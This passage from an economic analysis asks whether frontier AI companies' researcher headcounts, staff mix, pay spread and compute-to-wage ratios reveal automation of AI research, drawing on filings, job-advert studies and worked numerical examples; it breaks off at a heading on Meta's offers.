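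Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the dispute. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the proportion of researchers stayed constant. They also assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on a press report of OpenAI's ratio in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published a year later, still calls the evidence on compute mixed.

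*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI agents and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks, so companies may face more than a simple choice between chips and people. If agents can do only some of the research, and a company adds many more chips to run them without adding people, each additional chip contributes less, which gives the company a reason to hire. But if the company has too few chips for experiments, adding agents or people won't help much.

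*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post arguing that AI will probably be able to speed up its own development, calls limited compute the best objection to that idea and then tries to answer it. The same objection is a problem for the view that automation raises demand for researchers. A company that is short of chips has to choose its experiments well, so it may place more value on researchers with good judgment without wanting to employ more researchers overall.

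### What would count against the demand view

The most serious objection to the demand view is that it seems to fit any outcome. Its supporters can explain rising research hiring by a stronger output effect, flat hiring by a balance between the two effects, and falling hiring by nearly complete automation or a shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues' headcount metric has the same weakness, since they allow that automation could raise or lower headcount. If a view predicts every outcome about as well as its rivals do, its likelihood ratio is always close to 1, so no hiring figure can support it.

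The staffing model allows a stricter test if supporters choose *s* and *e* before they look at the data. Someone who believes that wages are 70% of the cost of research and that the elasticity is 2 has to expect more researchers than at the start until AI does 82% of the human work. That version of the view would be wrong if a company had growing funds and enough chips, AI did half of its research work, and its research staff shrank. Supporters could then lower the elasticity, but they would be accepting that displacement was stronger.

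Pay is another test. If people are moving to more valuable tasks, companies should be willing to pay more for those who do them well. If pay stagnated for the researchers who choose and interpret experiments while automation was advancing and there was no glut of candidates, that would count against the mechanism Gans and Goldfarb describe. Rising pay would be weaker evidence for it, because competition between companies can raise pay without any automation.

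Records of how researchers spend their time would show the mechanism more directly. Chan and colleagues propose software that would track the hours researchers spend on activities such as coding, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. If the demand view is right, researchers should spend the hours AI saves on coding on bottleneck tasks, and the company should complete more projects. If AI took over most of the coding and the company completed no more research than before, there would be no output effect to sustain hiring.

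Comparing research teams at the same company would be most informative, since a shortage of cash or candidates would affect them all. Outsiders would need to know each team's AI use as well as its headcount. If the teams that automated most also grew at least as fast as the others, that would support the demand view. If they consistently grew more slowly despite having enough compute, the output effect would have been too weak to offset the work that AI took over.

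## The case for watching staff mix, pay spread and the ratio of compute to wages

Growth makes headcount hard to interpret, because a company that raises more money can hire more people in every role. Growth affects proportions less. If a company doubles every research team, keeps the same pay scale and buys twice as much compute, its headcount doubles, but the share of junior staff, the relative gap between high and low pay, and compute spending per dollar of wages stay the same. On the composition view, automation should change these proportions even while a company expands, so they are better signals than totals.

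This view can leave open whether automation raises or lowers demand for researchers, but it still needs a prediction for each proportion and a way to rule out other causes of the same change.

### Juniors, seniors and the people who check the code

If AI takes over work that companies usually give to beginners, such as fixing bugs and running routine experiments, the junior share of a company's researchers could fall even as it hires more juniors and nobody loses a job. For example, if a company grows from 100 junior and 100 senior researchers to 120 juniors and 240 seniors, the junior share falls from a half to a third. To see whether AI might be the cause, the company could ask its researchers how far AI tools could replace a newly hired junior, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

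Whether AI replaces beginners first may depend on its level of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work while more knowledgeable people manage and specialise in solving problems. In the model, AI uses computing power to imitate a person with a given level of knowledge. An AI with a beginner's knowledge would presumably compete with beginners and give experienced researchers more to supervise. An AI with an expert's knowledge might let beginners do work that used to need an expert, which could raise the junior share of staff.

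Asirvatham and Mokski, in *The future of the firm*, write from inside a frontier company. They were both 24 when they started managing teams at OpenAI, but their teams consist of AI agents. The essay appeared on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* blog on 28 October 2026, with a note that the views are their own. It describes three places where AI might enter a company's organisation chart, which Park (2026), in *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까*, a Korean summary, sets out in detail:

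- In "the promoting", every employee gets AI workers underneath them. Everyone becomes a manager, and the bottom rung for newcomers disappears.
- In "the interleaving", managers add AI team members alongside the human ones. The company may employ fewer people, but those who stay cover a wider range of work.
- In "the layering", AI sits between executives and ordinary staff. It gathers information from below, and decisions become more centralised.

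The promotion scenario would remove entry-level work, while the layering scenario would seem to threaten middle managers more than beginners. An observer who looked only at the junior share of staff could miss layering completely.

The two essayists' own careers also show that "junior" can describe either a person's experience or the work they do. A company might hire as many 24-year-olds as before but give none of them junior work. Data on years of experience would then show no change, even though young staff had very different duties.

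Job titles are also a poor guide to the other change in staff mix that automation should bring, a move from writing code to directing and checking it. An engineer who stops writing code and reviews the work of six agents all day may still have "software engineer" on a LinkedIn profile. The duties listed in job adverts are a better guide. But Chan and colleagues expect automation to speed up the development of checking tools too, so the share of people who check AI's work might rise for a while and then fall.

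Causes other than AI can also shift the staff mix. A company short of money may stop hiring beginners because they take up experienced people's time, and one that is opening new research areas needs people who can lead teams. Customers or regulators may demand more review. Promotions also change the mix during a hiring freeze. If a company with 100 juniors and 100 seniors stops hiring and promotes 20 juniors a year, after two years it will have 60 juniors and 140 seniors, and the junior share will have fallen from 50% to 30%.

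A fall in junior hiring is more informative when the company has plenty of money. Junior staff become senior staff, so hiring fewer of them saves money now but creates a shortage later. A rich company that accepts this risk may expect to need fewer senior researchers in a few years, or it may plan to recruit them from rivals. In the first case, the cut reflects what the company expects AI to do, which may be well ahead of what AI already does there.

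### The spread of performance and pay

Chan and colleagues expect useful AI tools to widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest. They reason that powerful tools make people who use them well much more productive than people who don't, and that this gap could compound as the tools improve.

The productivity gap between researchers can widen as a difference or as a ratio, but only a wider ratio shows that AI favours some researchers over others. Suppose two researchers can each test ten ideas a year. She has better judgment, so six of her ideas work and only three of his do. If AI lets both of them test 50 ideas, she has 30 successes and he has 15. The difference has grown from 3 to 15, but she is still twice as productive. If she also directs agents better, and tests 100 ideas to his 50, she has 60 successes and is four times as productive. Outsiders should compare pay as a ratio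 for the same reason. An equal percentage raise for everyone increases the difference between the highest and lowest salaries without changing the ratio between them.

AI might also narrow the pay spread. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, study technical change that standardises tasks, so that output depends less on the worker's skill. One of their examples is customer service, where workers once had to understand the products and now read scripted answers from a computer. A coding agent could do something similar for research engineers if mediocre and excellent programmers get nearly the same code from it. Automation could then narrow the spread among engineers while widening it among the scientists who choose experiments, so the spread across all researchers might barely change.

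According to Park, *The future of the firm* argues that someone whose job is 90% automated can take on a goal ten times as large, so productivity and wages may both rise. This requires that people still add something to production and that customers want ten times the output. In research, that means there must still be bottleneck tasks for people to do and enough worthwhile projects. If everyone moved up one level together, the ratio between high and low pay might not change.

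One of Asirvatham and Mokski's four big questions about such companies is whether pay disparity will rise or fall. *The Participation Economy*, another OpenAI publication, warns G20 ministers that incomes could diverge if some workers direct agents while others are managed by them. Inside a frontier company, that would mean a small group of highly paid researchers who set the direction and a larger group who do whatever the agents can't.

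Asirvatham and Mokski expect many more small firms alongside giant AI holding companies, which could distort measurements of pay. If a frontier company's best researchers can do more with agents than they used to do with a team, some may leave to found small firms. The pay spread inside the company would then narrow because its highest earners had left, even though inequality among AI researchers as a whole had grown. The company's research headcount would also fall, and if it bought the new firms' results, that spending would not appear under wages.

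Nobody can measure research performance directly, so Chan and colleagues suggest proxies: salary, compute allowance, number of code changes, and completion of agreed goals, adjusted for difficulty. They acknowledge that goals may leave out the most important contributions, that credit is hard to assign in a team, and that a long unproductive spell can come before a breakthrough. Counting code changes has become a particularly poor method, because a researcher who lets AI agents write code freely will have a very high count.

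A researcher's pay depends on what rivals would offer and when shares are granted, as well as on what the researcher produces. If two equally good researchers each receive $1 million of shares, one just before the share price triples and the other just after, the first ends up with $3 million and the second with $1 million. Competition for a few famous researchers can also widen the pay spread, whether or not AI has made them more productive.

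Personal compute budgets don't depend on the share price, but they have other problems. A researcher who trains large models needs far more compute than one who studies how a small model works, regardless of talent. Managers also give more compute to people they already believe in, and those people then get more done because they have more compute. A widening spread in budgets might therefore show only that the company had concentrated on fewer, larger projects. Comparing people who do similar work would reduce this problem, but only the company could make that comparison.

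### What the company spends on compute for each dollar of wages

The capital share is the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to compute. Chan and colleagues expect it to rise with automation, because a company then pays for chips to do work it used to pay people to do.

Suppose a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers' wages one year, then $26 billion and $4 billion the next. Leaving other costs aside, its capital share rises from 8/10 (80%) to 26/30 (about 87%), and its compute spending per dollar of wages rises from $4 to $6.50. But the wage bill has also doubled, so someone who looked only at wages would conclude that the company needed many more researchers.

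Automation could explain the whole change. If each project needs as much compute as before and AI labour is free, the company runs 26 / 8 = 3.25 times as many projects for twice the wages. Each project then takes about 62% as much human work as before, and AI does the other 38%.

A company that had automated nothing could report the same figures if it had decided to train much larger models or if its suppliers had raised the price of chips. Chan and colleagues add that the company might just be using compute wastefully.

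Companies pay researchers partly in stock, so a fall in the share price could also produce the whole increase in the capital share. If the second year's stock had been worth $2.5 billion more, wages would have been $6.5 billion and the capital share would have stayed at 80%. A rise in the share price can hide automation. With an extra $5 billion of stock in the second year's pay, the capital share would be 26 / 35, or 74%, which is lower than before AI took over any of the work.

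Cheaper chips could raise or lower a company's spending on compute relative to wages. The company pays less for each chip but buys more of them, and the net effect depends on how easily compute replaces labour. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that elasticity were 2.58 and roughly zero. If the price of compute halves, a standard production model with an elasticity of 2.58 predicts that compute spending per dollar of wages will triple from $4 to about $12, for a capital share of 92%. With an elasticity of zero, the model predicts that spending will fall to $2 per dollar of wages, for a capital share of 67%.

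Knowing how a company divides its compute would help distinguish these explanations. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to serving customers, and to internal inference, which is running AI systems such as coding and research agents for the company's own staff. The table continues the invented example, with spending in billions of dollars. In it, automation and larger training runs produce the same capital share but very different splits of compute.

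| | Training and experiments | Agents for staff | Wages | Capital share | Agents' share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 80% | 6% |
| Second year: automation | 19 | 7 | 4 | 87% | 27% |
| Second year: larger training runs | 25 | 1 | 4 | 87% | 4% |
| Second year: dearer chips | 24.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 87% | 6% |

Neither higher chip prices nor a change in the share price would affect the split. If the company reported compute in operations instead of dollars, as Chan and colleagues propose, the last row would show no growth in compute.

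Agents' share of compute is an imperfect measure of automation. More efficient models could do more work on fewer chips, which would make the share fall as automation advanced. An agent may also use little compute to design and launch an experiment that uses a great deal, and the company would record most of the total under experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal inference with the compute that serves customers, because both should grow in a company that is merely expanding. But the comparison would also shift if the company moved chips from its staff to its customers because investors wanted revenue.

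### Earlier estimates of the staff share

The most detailed public estimates of staff costs relative to compute cover models from 2020 to 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) examined GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. To estimate staff costs, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper, estimated how much of their time each had given, and multiplied by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including stock. Their compute costs included experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run.

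Staff made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing each model. Compute and energy made up the rest, which implies a capital share of 51% to 71%. When Cottier and colleagues left stock out of pay, the staff share fell to between about a fifth and a third. Including or excluding stock can therefore change the result by more than the seven points in the invented example.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the cost of hardware from $4 million to $90 million, yet the staff share changed little. AI could do little of the research at the time, so the share's stability during this growth offers some support for the composition view. But this compares only two models, and Cottier and colleagues caution against extrapolating the staff share to later ones.

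They also spread the price of chips over their useful life. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy. If staff had cost $50 million, the capital share would be 94% using the purchase price and 44% using the cost of the training run. If an analyst counted the whole purchase in the year it was made, a company that buys its chips might therefore look far more automated than one that rents them.

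The sums are now much larger, and stock matters more. Stock accounted for nearly four fifths of the increase in Anthropic's wage bill in the first half of 2026. According to a Fortune headline from November 2026, the average Anthropic employee's wealth would be over $40 million after the planned stock market listing. For 5,300 people, that is more than $200 billion, or over thirty years of wages at the current rate. Analysts have to separate gains on shares employees already own from the annual cost of employing them, or the capital share becomes meaningless.

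The capital share also becomes less sensitive to automation as it approaches 100%. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income in the whole economy falls from 60% to 45%. At a company where wages are 20% of research spending, free AI labour that halved the human work in each project would raise the capital share from 80% to 89%. Compute spending per dollar of wages would double, from $4 to $8, so the ratio makes the change easier to see.

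### Which of these an outsider can calculate

Staff mix is the only one of the three measures that outsiders can calculate with much confidence today. Job adverts describe duties and required experience, and professional profiles give some idea of who already works at a company. Chan and colleagues identify researcher headcount as a feasible starting point for third parties. The results will be rough, but an outsider can apply the same rules every month and look for a change.

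Outsiders mostly can't measure pay spread, because a company's total wage bill gives an average at best and public data on individual pay are patchy. Chan and colleagues consider salary data fairly sensitive, partly because publishing it could cause friction among staff, so companies are unlikely to volunteer it. Personal compute budgets are also hard for outsiders to observe because they are internal records.

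An outsider needs figures for both research wages and research compute to calculate the capital share. Chan and colleagues think companies could calculate it easily from their existing accounts, and suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish an industry-wide figure. Their list of metrics that third parties could estimate from public sources omits the capital share but includes the division of compute. Outsiders can estimate that division roughly from spending, but not in enough detail to separate compute used for agents from compute used for experiments.

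Anthropic's published wage bill of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026 at least sets an upper limit on what it paid researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider estimated its spending on research compute in the same six months at $10 billion. The capital share would be 76% if every employee were a researcher and 90% if researchers received a third of the wages. That 14-point gap, which comes from uncertainty about who counts as a researcher, is twice the rise from 80% to 87% that the outsider hoped to detect.

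## Whether AI companies are hiring fewer researchers and engineers

Anthropic has nearly eighteen times as many employees as it had in late 2023, and OpenAI has about six times as many. But these totals don't separate researchers and engineers from other staff. To assess research and engineering jobs, outsiders have to combine the headcounts with job adverts and what managers say about their plans.

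### Headcount since 2023

*The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha, late 2023) reported that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic had tripled again by November 2024, when Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had about 950 people. He said growth had already slowed in the preceding months because the company wanted to be more careful about how it grew. Anthropic later filed a figure of about 940 for the end of that year, which is consistent with a pause. AI could do little research at the time, so automation was not the reason headcount levelled off.

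The pause didn't last. Anthropic reported a headcount of about 5,300 for 30 September 2026, so it added an average of about 208 people a month over 21 months. It has kept revising its filing, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) is dated 10 November.

Figures for OpenAI's headcount come from journalists and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year there, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that time. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* put the total at about 4,500.

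| Company | Date | Staff | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | late 2023 | 300 | press report |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | about 950 | stated by chief executive |
| Anthropic | end of 2024 | about 940 | filed |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | roughly 5,000 | outside estimate |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | filed |
| OpenAI | late 2023 | 770 | press report |
| OpenAI | mid-2024 | just over 1,000 | former employee |
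| OpenAI | mid-2025 | over 3,000 | former employee |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | press report, unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | end of 2026 | about 8,000 | reported plan |

Mixing estimated and filed headcounts can make hiring appear to slow when it hasn't, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign of automation. The June 2026 estimate for Anthropic comes from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a short online commentary. Compared with the filed figure for September, it implies that Anthropic added only about 300 people in four months, or 75 a month, when its average since 2024 had been 208. Hiring may have slowed that summer, or the estimate may have been too high. If the company had grown at a constant rate between its two filed figures, it would have had about 3,800 employees at the start of June.

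OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), a chart of the company's leaders, gave its headcount as roughly 4,500 on 26 March. A later version of the chart, also titled *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), gave the same number on 16 July. It seems much more likely that nobody had updated the figure than that OpenAI had stopped growing during a recruitment drive.

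According to Mentat, Google had about 32,000 employees when it first passed $30 billion in annual revenue, around six times as many as Anthropic had at a similar level of revenue. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million for the twelve months to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

Revenue per employee is not a good measure of automation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year before, and no company could have multiplied its staff by fourteen in that time, even if AI had done none of the work. Like a power station, Anthropic also has high revenue per employee because it sells the output of very expensive machines. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, or 55% of its revenue.

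Google DeepMind's headcount is harder to track because Alphabet publishes a single figure for the whole group. The headcount at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, depends heavily on whether it includes the people who label and write training data. Of the other developers, Meta is the most informative case because its AI division has both frozen hiring and cut jobs.

### Plans, freezes and cuts

At a live-streamed town hall on 26 January 2026, Altman promised to "dramatically slow down" OpenAI's growth after someone asked whether AI had changed how the company hires and interviews. Gairola (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*, noted that OpenAI was still adding workers. IT Brief UK reported that Altman expected that, as AI co-workers took on more knowledge work, many companies would face the same decision. He thought those slow to adopt AI would eventually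 lose to competitors.

Eight weeks later, however, Fortune (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI had also expanded its office space in San Francisco to over a million square feet.

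Under the plan, OpenAI would add about 375 people a month, up from roughly 165 a month between mid-2025 and March 2026.

The two could be consistent if Altman meant that OpenAI would grow more slowly than it would have without AI, or if he had particular teams in mind. Competition is a simpler explanation. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connects the plan to a push to sell to businesses, when card payment data suggested that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. The plan also weakens the theory that a shortage of cash prompted January's announcement, since a company worried about paying its staff would be unlikely to plan to hire 3,500 more.

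It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept to the plan. If it had grown steadily under the plan, it would have had about 5,900 employees by mid-July. OpenAI was still advertising 749 roles across 33 teams on 21 August, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which monitors the company's job board. FirstIn had also recorded 55 jobs as "filled or pulled". Outsiders can't tell which, because an advert disappears whether the company has hired someone or given up on the post.

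The episode is a reason for anyone using staffing as a signal to give little weight to what executives say about future hiring. In February 2026, Altman's statement looked like good evidence for the displacement view, but by the end of March it mostly showed how quickly plans can change.

In August 2025, Meta froze hiring in its AI division after an expensive recruitment campaign, and in October it cut about 600 jobs at Meta Superintelligence Labs, leaving just under 3,000 people there. The cuts affected Meta's long-standing research group and its product and infrastructure teams, but not the new lab where it had placed its most prized recruits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

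That reason does not involve AI doing the work. Bureaucracy is a common complaint in large research organisations, and Meta had just hired new leaders with their own ideas about whom they needed. Meta's models were also widely thought to be falling behind at the time, so the reorganisation was more likely a response to that than a result of successful automation. Yet someone who saw only the headcount would have seen a well-funded company cut its AI staff by about a sixth, which is very close to what the displacement view predicts.

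In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 people who annotated data for its chatbot, Grok, and said it would put more effort into specialist tutors with knowledge of fields such as science and finance. The annotators were not research staff, but a company-wide headcount includes them, so their loss would hide the hiring of, for example, 100 researchers.

### Epoch AI's study of open roles

Job adverts at least let outsiders separate research from other work. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026, sorted them by function, and compared the mix at Anthropic and OpenAI with the mix a year earlier. They also read individual adverts for clues about products, customers and supplies of data and compute.

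Go-to-market roles had become the largest category of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, while research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Technical jobs that help customers adopt AI, such as forward deployed engineer, solutions architect and AI success engineer, grew fastest. Their share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of what they buy.

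Just over half of each company's sales openings were in the United States. Anthropic had 29% of its sales openings in Europe, compared with 21% for OpenAI, while OpenAI had a larger share in Asia and the Pacific. Each company had ten roles for selling to American government bodies. Companies with fast-growing revenue and a market that is still largely open would be expected to hire this way, and the pattern would look much the same whether AI was doing a tenth of their research or most of it.

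The share of openings that are for research is not a reliable way to compare automation across companies. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, the newsletter analysis from around New Year 2026, classified 36% of Google DeepMind's openings as research and only 6% as go-to-market. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so those jobs appear on another part of Google's careers site. DeepMind's research share is five times as high as OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that DeepMind has automated less.

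Even for a single company, the numbers depend on who sorts the job openings. The newsletter put go-to-market at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above what Denain and Hutcheson found some two months later. Its category included marketing and partnerships, which may account for part of the gap. The newsletter also found only 708 openings at three companies combined, whereas OpenAI alone seems to have had about 700 in March, when its 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its list. OpenAI may have been advertising far more jobs by March, or the newsletter's count, made by having Anthropic's Claude Code read the careers pages, may have missed some.

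The disagreement is larger still for research at OpenAI. The newsletter found seven research postings across ten named research teams, whereas 7% of about 700 is roughly 49, or between 39 and 63 allowing for rounding. A sevenfold increase in two months is hard to believe, so it is more likely that the two analyses defined research differently. In March, for example, OpenAI advertised for a research engineer to get AI models running on a portable consumer device, which could reasonably count as research or as product work.

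The newsletter offers three explanations for the seven postings: the research teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting through private channels, or the company had finished its research phase and moved on to products. Its author favours the last, mainly because OpenAI had 31 openings for product engineers. But OpenAI is unlikely to consider its research finished, because its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as a central aim.

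### A smaller share can mean more jobs

A company's research openings can increase even as their share of all its openings falls. If a company has 300 open roles and 20% are in research, it has 60 research openings. If it later advertises 600 roles and the research share has dropped to 12%, it has 72. The number of research openings falls only when the share shrinks by a larger factor than the total grows. With the same drop in share, this company would have fewer research openings only if its total had grown by less than two thirds.

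The rising share of go-to-market openings doesn't imply cuts elsewhere either. If Anthropic had 100 openings in March 2025, 17 of them in go-to-market, it could have kept the other 83, added 20 go-to-market jobs, and reached 37 out of 120, the 31% that Denain and Hutcheson found. OpenAI's share could have risen from 18% to 28% if it added 14 such jobs for every 100 existing openings. Both companies were growing quickly enough for this to be plausible. The study reports how the go-to-market share changed over the year but gives the research figure only for March 2026, so it can't settle whether research openings rose or fell.

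Combining the research share of openings with the filed headcounts gives an estimate of how much Anthropic's research staff has grown. The estimate assumes that a third of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024, about 313 people, did research, and that research made up 12% of the growth since then, the same share as in the March 2026 openings. Anthropic would then have added about 523 researchers and now have about 836, more than two and a half times as many as before. If half the staff had been researchers at the end of 2024, the total would still have more than doubled, from 470 to 993.

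The second assumption is weaker, because one research advert may produce more or fewer hires than one sales advert. If research made up only 6% of the growth, the first estimate would fall from 836 to 575, but Anthropic would still have added about 262 researchers. The research staff could have shrunk only if researchers left faster than new ones arrived while the company was openly recruiting them.

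It is less clear whether Anthropic is hiring fewer researchers *per year*. It added about 640 people in the year to the end of 2024, and has since added people at a rate of about 2,490 a year, 12% of which is 299 researchers a year. If a third of the earlier additions were researchers, Anthropic added 213 that year, and annual research hiring has since increased by 40%. If half were researchers, it added 320, and research hiring has fallen slightly. The research team could therefore have more than doubled while the company recruits researchers no faster than in 2024.

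OpenAI's plan to add 3,500 people would add about 245 researchers if the 7% share in March applied to all of them, which is a modest number for a company of its size. This is a net increase, so OpenAI would have to hire more than 245 researchers to make up for departures.

### What the adverts describe

The text of a job advert can be more informative than the job's category. In March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for two teams that build training environments. Its Environment Scaling team builds reinforcement learning environments and manages outside suppliers of them, and its Universes team builds highly realistic settings where agents can practise long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for a Synthetic RL team, which develops training methods based on simulators, AI-generated feedback, and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or interacting with copies of itself.

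All three teams work on making agents more capable with less human effort. Long tasks are particularly important for research. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Training models to do that requires long, realistic exercises like those the Universes team builds.

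However, the same exercises would also help an agent that prepares accounts or books travel, and it is unclear from the adverts which use comes first. An advert for environments made up of research problems, such as designing an experiment and interpreting its results, would be a much more direct sign of automated research.

Even such an advert would be evidence only of what a company is trying to do. A company would probably want people to improve the system whether it had already automated half its research or had barely begun, so the advert is almost no evidence that AI does half the research (its likelihood ratio is near 1). It is stronger evidence that the company is pursuing automation, but OpenAI and Anthropic announce that themselves.

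Companies also obtain human data in different ways. xAI had 27 openings for this work in March 2026, half a year after its cuts, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no roles dedicated to labelling. Denain and Hutcheson note that these three either outsource the work or recruit for it less visibly. Replacing human annotators with AI feedback would reduce xAI's headcount, but if Anthropic outsources its labelling, the same change there would reduce a contractor's headcount instead.

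Many other adverts concern compute. OpenAI advertised 21 chip roles. Anthropic, which doesn't design its own chips, had none, but it was hiring engineers to oversee the data centres that partners build for it, along with three lawyers to negotiate the contracts. On the composition view, such hiring could be a sign of automation, because a company that is replacing research labour with machines will need people to obtain and run them. But it would need many of the same people just to serve its customers.

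An outsider could also use Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings to check whether the work described in adverts for research engineers has changed from implementing experiments to supervising agents that implement them.

### Engineers

Engineers are a better test of the displacement view than researchers, because AI has taken over coding more completely than any other part of the work. If companies whose models write most of their code still want more engineers, automating an occupation's central task isn't enough to reduce demand for workers in that occupation, at least in a fast-growing company.

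So far, AI companies still want more engineers. ITPro counted 50 openings for engineers and designers at Anthropic. A few weeks later, Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic had five product and engineering openings for work on Claude Code, and that OpenAI had ten for work on Codex, its rival coding tool. The teams that build these coding agents presumably use them as heavily as anyone and have the fewest obstacles to doing so. Anthropic's technical staff has grown, yet a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Both can happen at once, since a manager who wanted ten more engineers but hired only seven has cut hiring and still has a larger team.

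Counts of engineering openings can mislead because the word "engineer" now covers such different jobs. In March, OpenAI listed 15 openings for a consumer device and seven for robotics, in addition to the 21 for chips. These 43 openings, nearly as many as its research openings, reflect OpenAI's entry into new businesses. They would have kept engineering recruitment up even if the company had stopped hiring people to write ordinary software.

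Customer-facing engineers distort the count further. About 120 of OpenAI's roughly 700 openings (17%) were for roles helping customers adopt AI, more than twice the number of research openings. A forward deployed engineer may write code, but spends much of the time learning how a client works and fitting AI into that work. A count of job titles containing "engineer" would include many of these posts and could overstate the demand for programmers. Demand for people who help customers use AI is booming, but it depends more on sales than on the progress of automated research.

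Researchers' work has changed too. OpenAI says its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often running several sessions at once, and that their use has grown faster than other teams'. They contribute code faster and run more experiments, and the agents succeed more often at increasingly complex tasks. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much as these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

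This roughly matches the division of labour in the demand view, where agents take over execution and people spend more time on decisions. OpenAI is describing its own success, but it had little to gain from adding the warning about bottlenecks, which makes the rest of its account somewhat more credible.

An automated intern would threaten beginners' jobs most, because companies used to give beginners the kind of well-defined task that takes a few days. But it is hard to tell whether frontier companies have cut entry-level engineering jobs. Anthropic's filed headcount and the shares in Epoch AI's study don't separate employees by experience. Adverts are an especially poor guide to junior hiring, because companies often recruit students through internships and one advert can cover a whole intake. Some of OpenAI's engineering adverts have also been open for more than two years, so they are weak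 evidence of current demand at any level.

A better test would be to track the years of experience required in new adverts for similar engineering jobs. If the minimum rose steadily across several teams while the number of openings held up, that would suggest AI was replacing juniors first. It would not be proof, because fast-growing companies also want people who need little training. Concern about quality can also restrain hiring by itself, as Anthropic's pause in late 2024 showed.

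### The wider software market

Evidence about young programmers is much better for the wider economy than for the frontier companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, after controlling for company-wide shocks. In July 2025, employment among software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

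Other causes are possible given the timing, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were beginning to reverse their pandemic hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no discernible disruption across the American economy. That doesn't contradict the payroll study, since a serious fall in employment among young developers would barely show in national figures, but it is evidence against treating AI as the main force in the labour market at that point.

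These findings are weak evidence about frontier companies, which were hiring through the same period. Semafor's report on OpenAI's plan contrasted it with a subdued American labour market in which more companies were pausing recruitment or laying people off, often citing AI. The difference is partly that OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI and have more work as more customers adopt it, while a typical employer of programmers buys AI to save money on software it needed anyway.

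Most programmers maintain business systems or build applications, so demand for them is weak evidence of how many people it takes to choose experiments or find out why a training run has failed. Frontier companies can use models they have not released, so automation might advance further there before it reaches anyone else. They also employ so few people that they could replace half their researchers without visibly affecting national employment. If anything, a poor market for young programmers makes it easier for Anthropic or OpenAI to recruit good ones, and could increase their junior hiring while it falls elsewhere.

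## What researcher pay and moves between companies show

Headcounts and job adverts roughly indicate how many people a company wants, but pay is a better guide to how much it values each of them. Since 2025 a few AI researchers have received offers worth far more than most chief executives earn. On the demand view, high pay like this would be expected if AI took over routine research and made human judgment more valuable. But employers may have other reasons to pay so much, and many of the best-known figures are for offers that researchers refused or for shares that rose in price after employees received them.

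### Meta's offers

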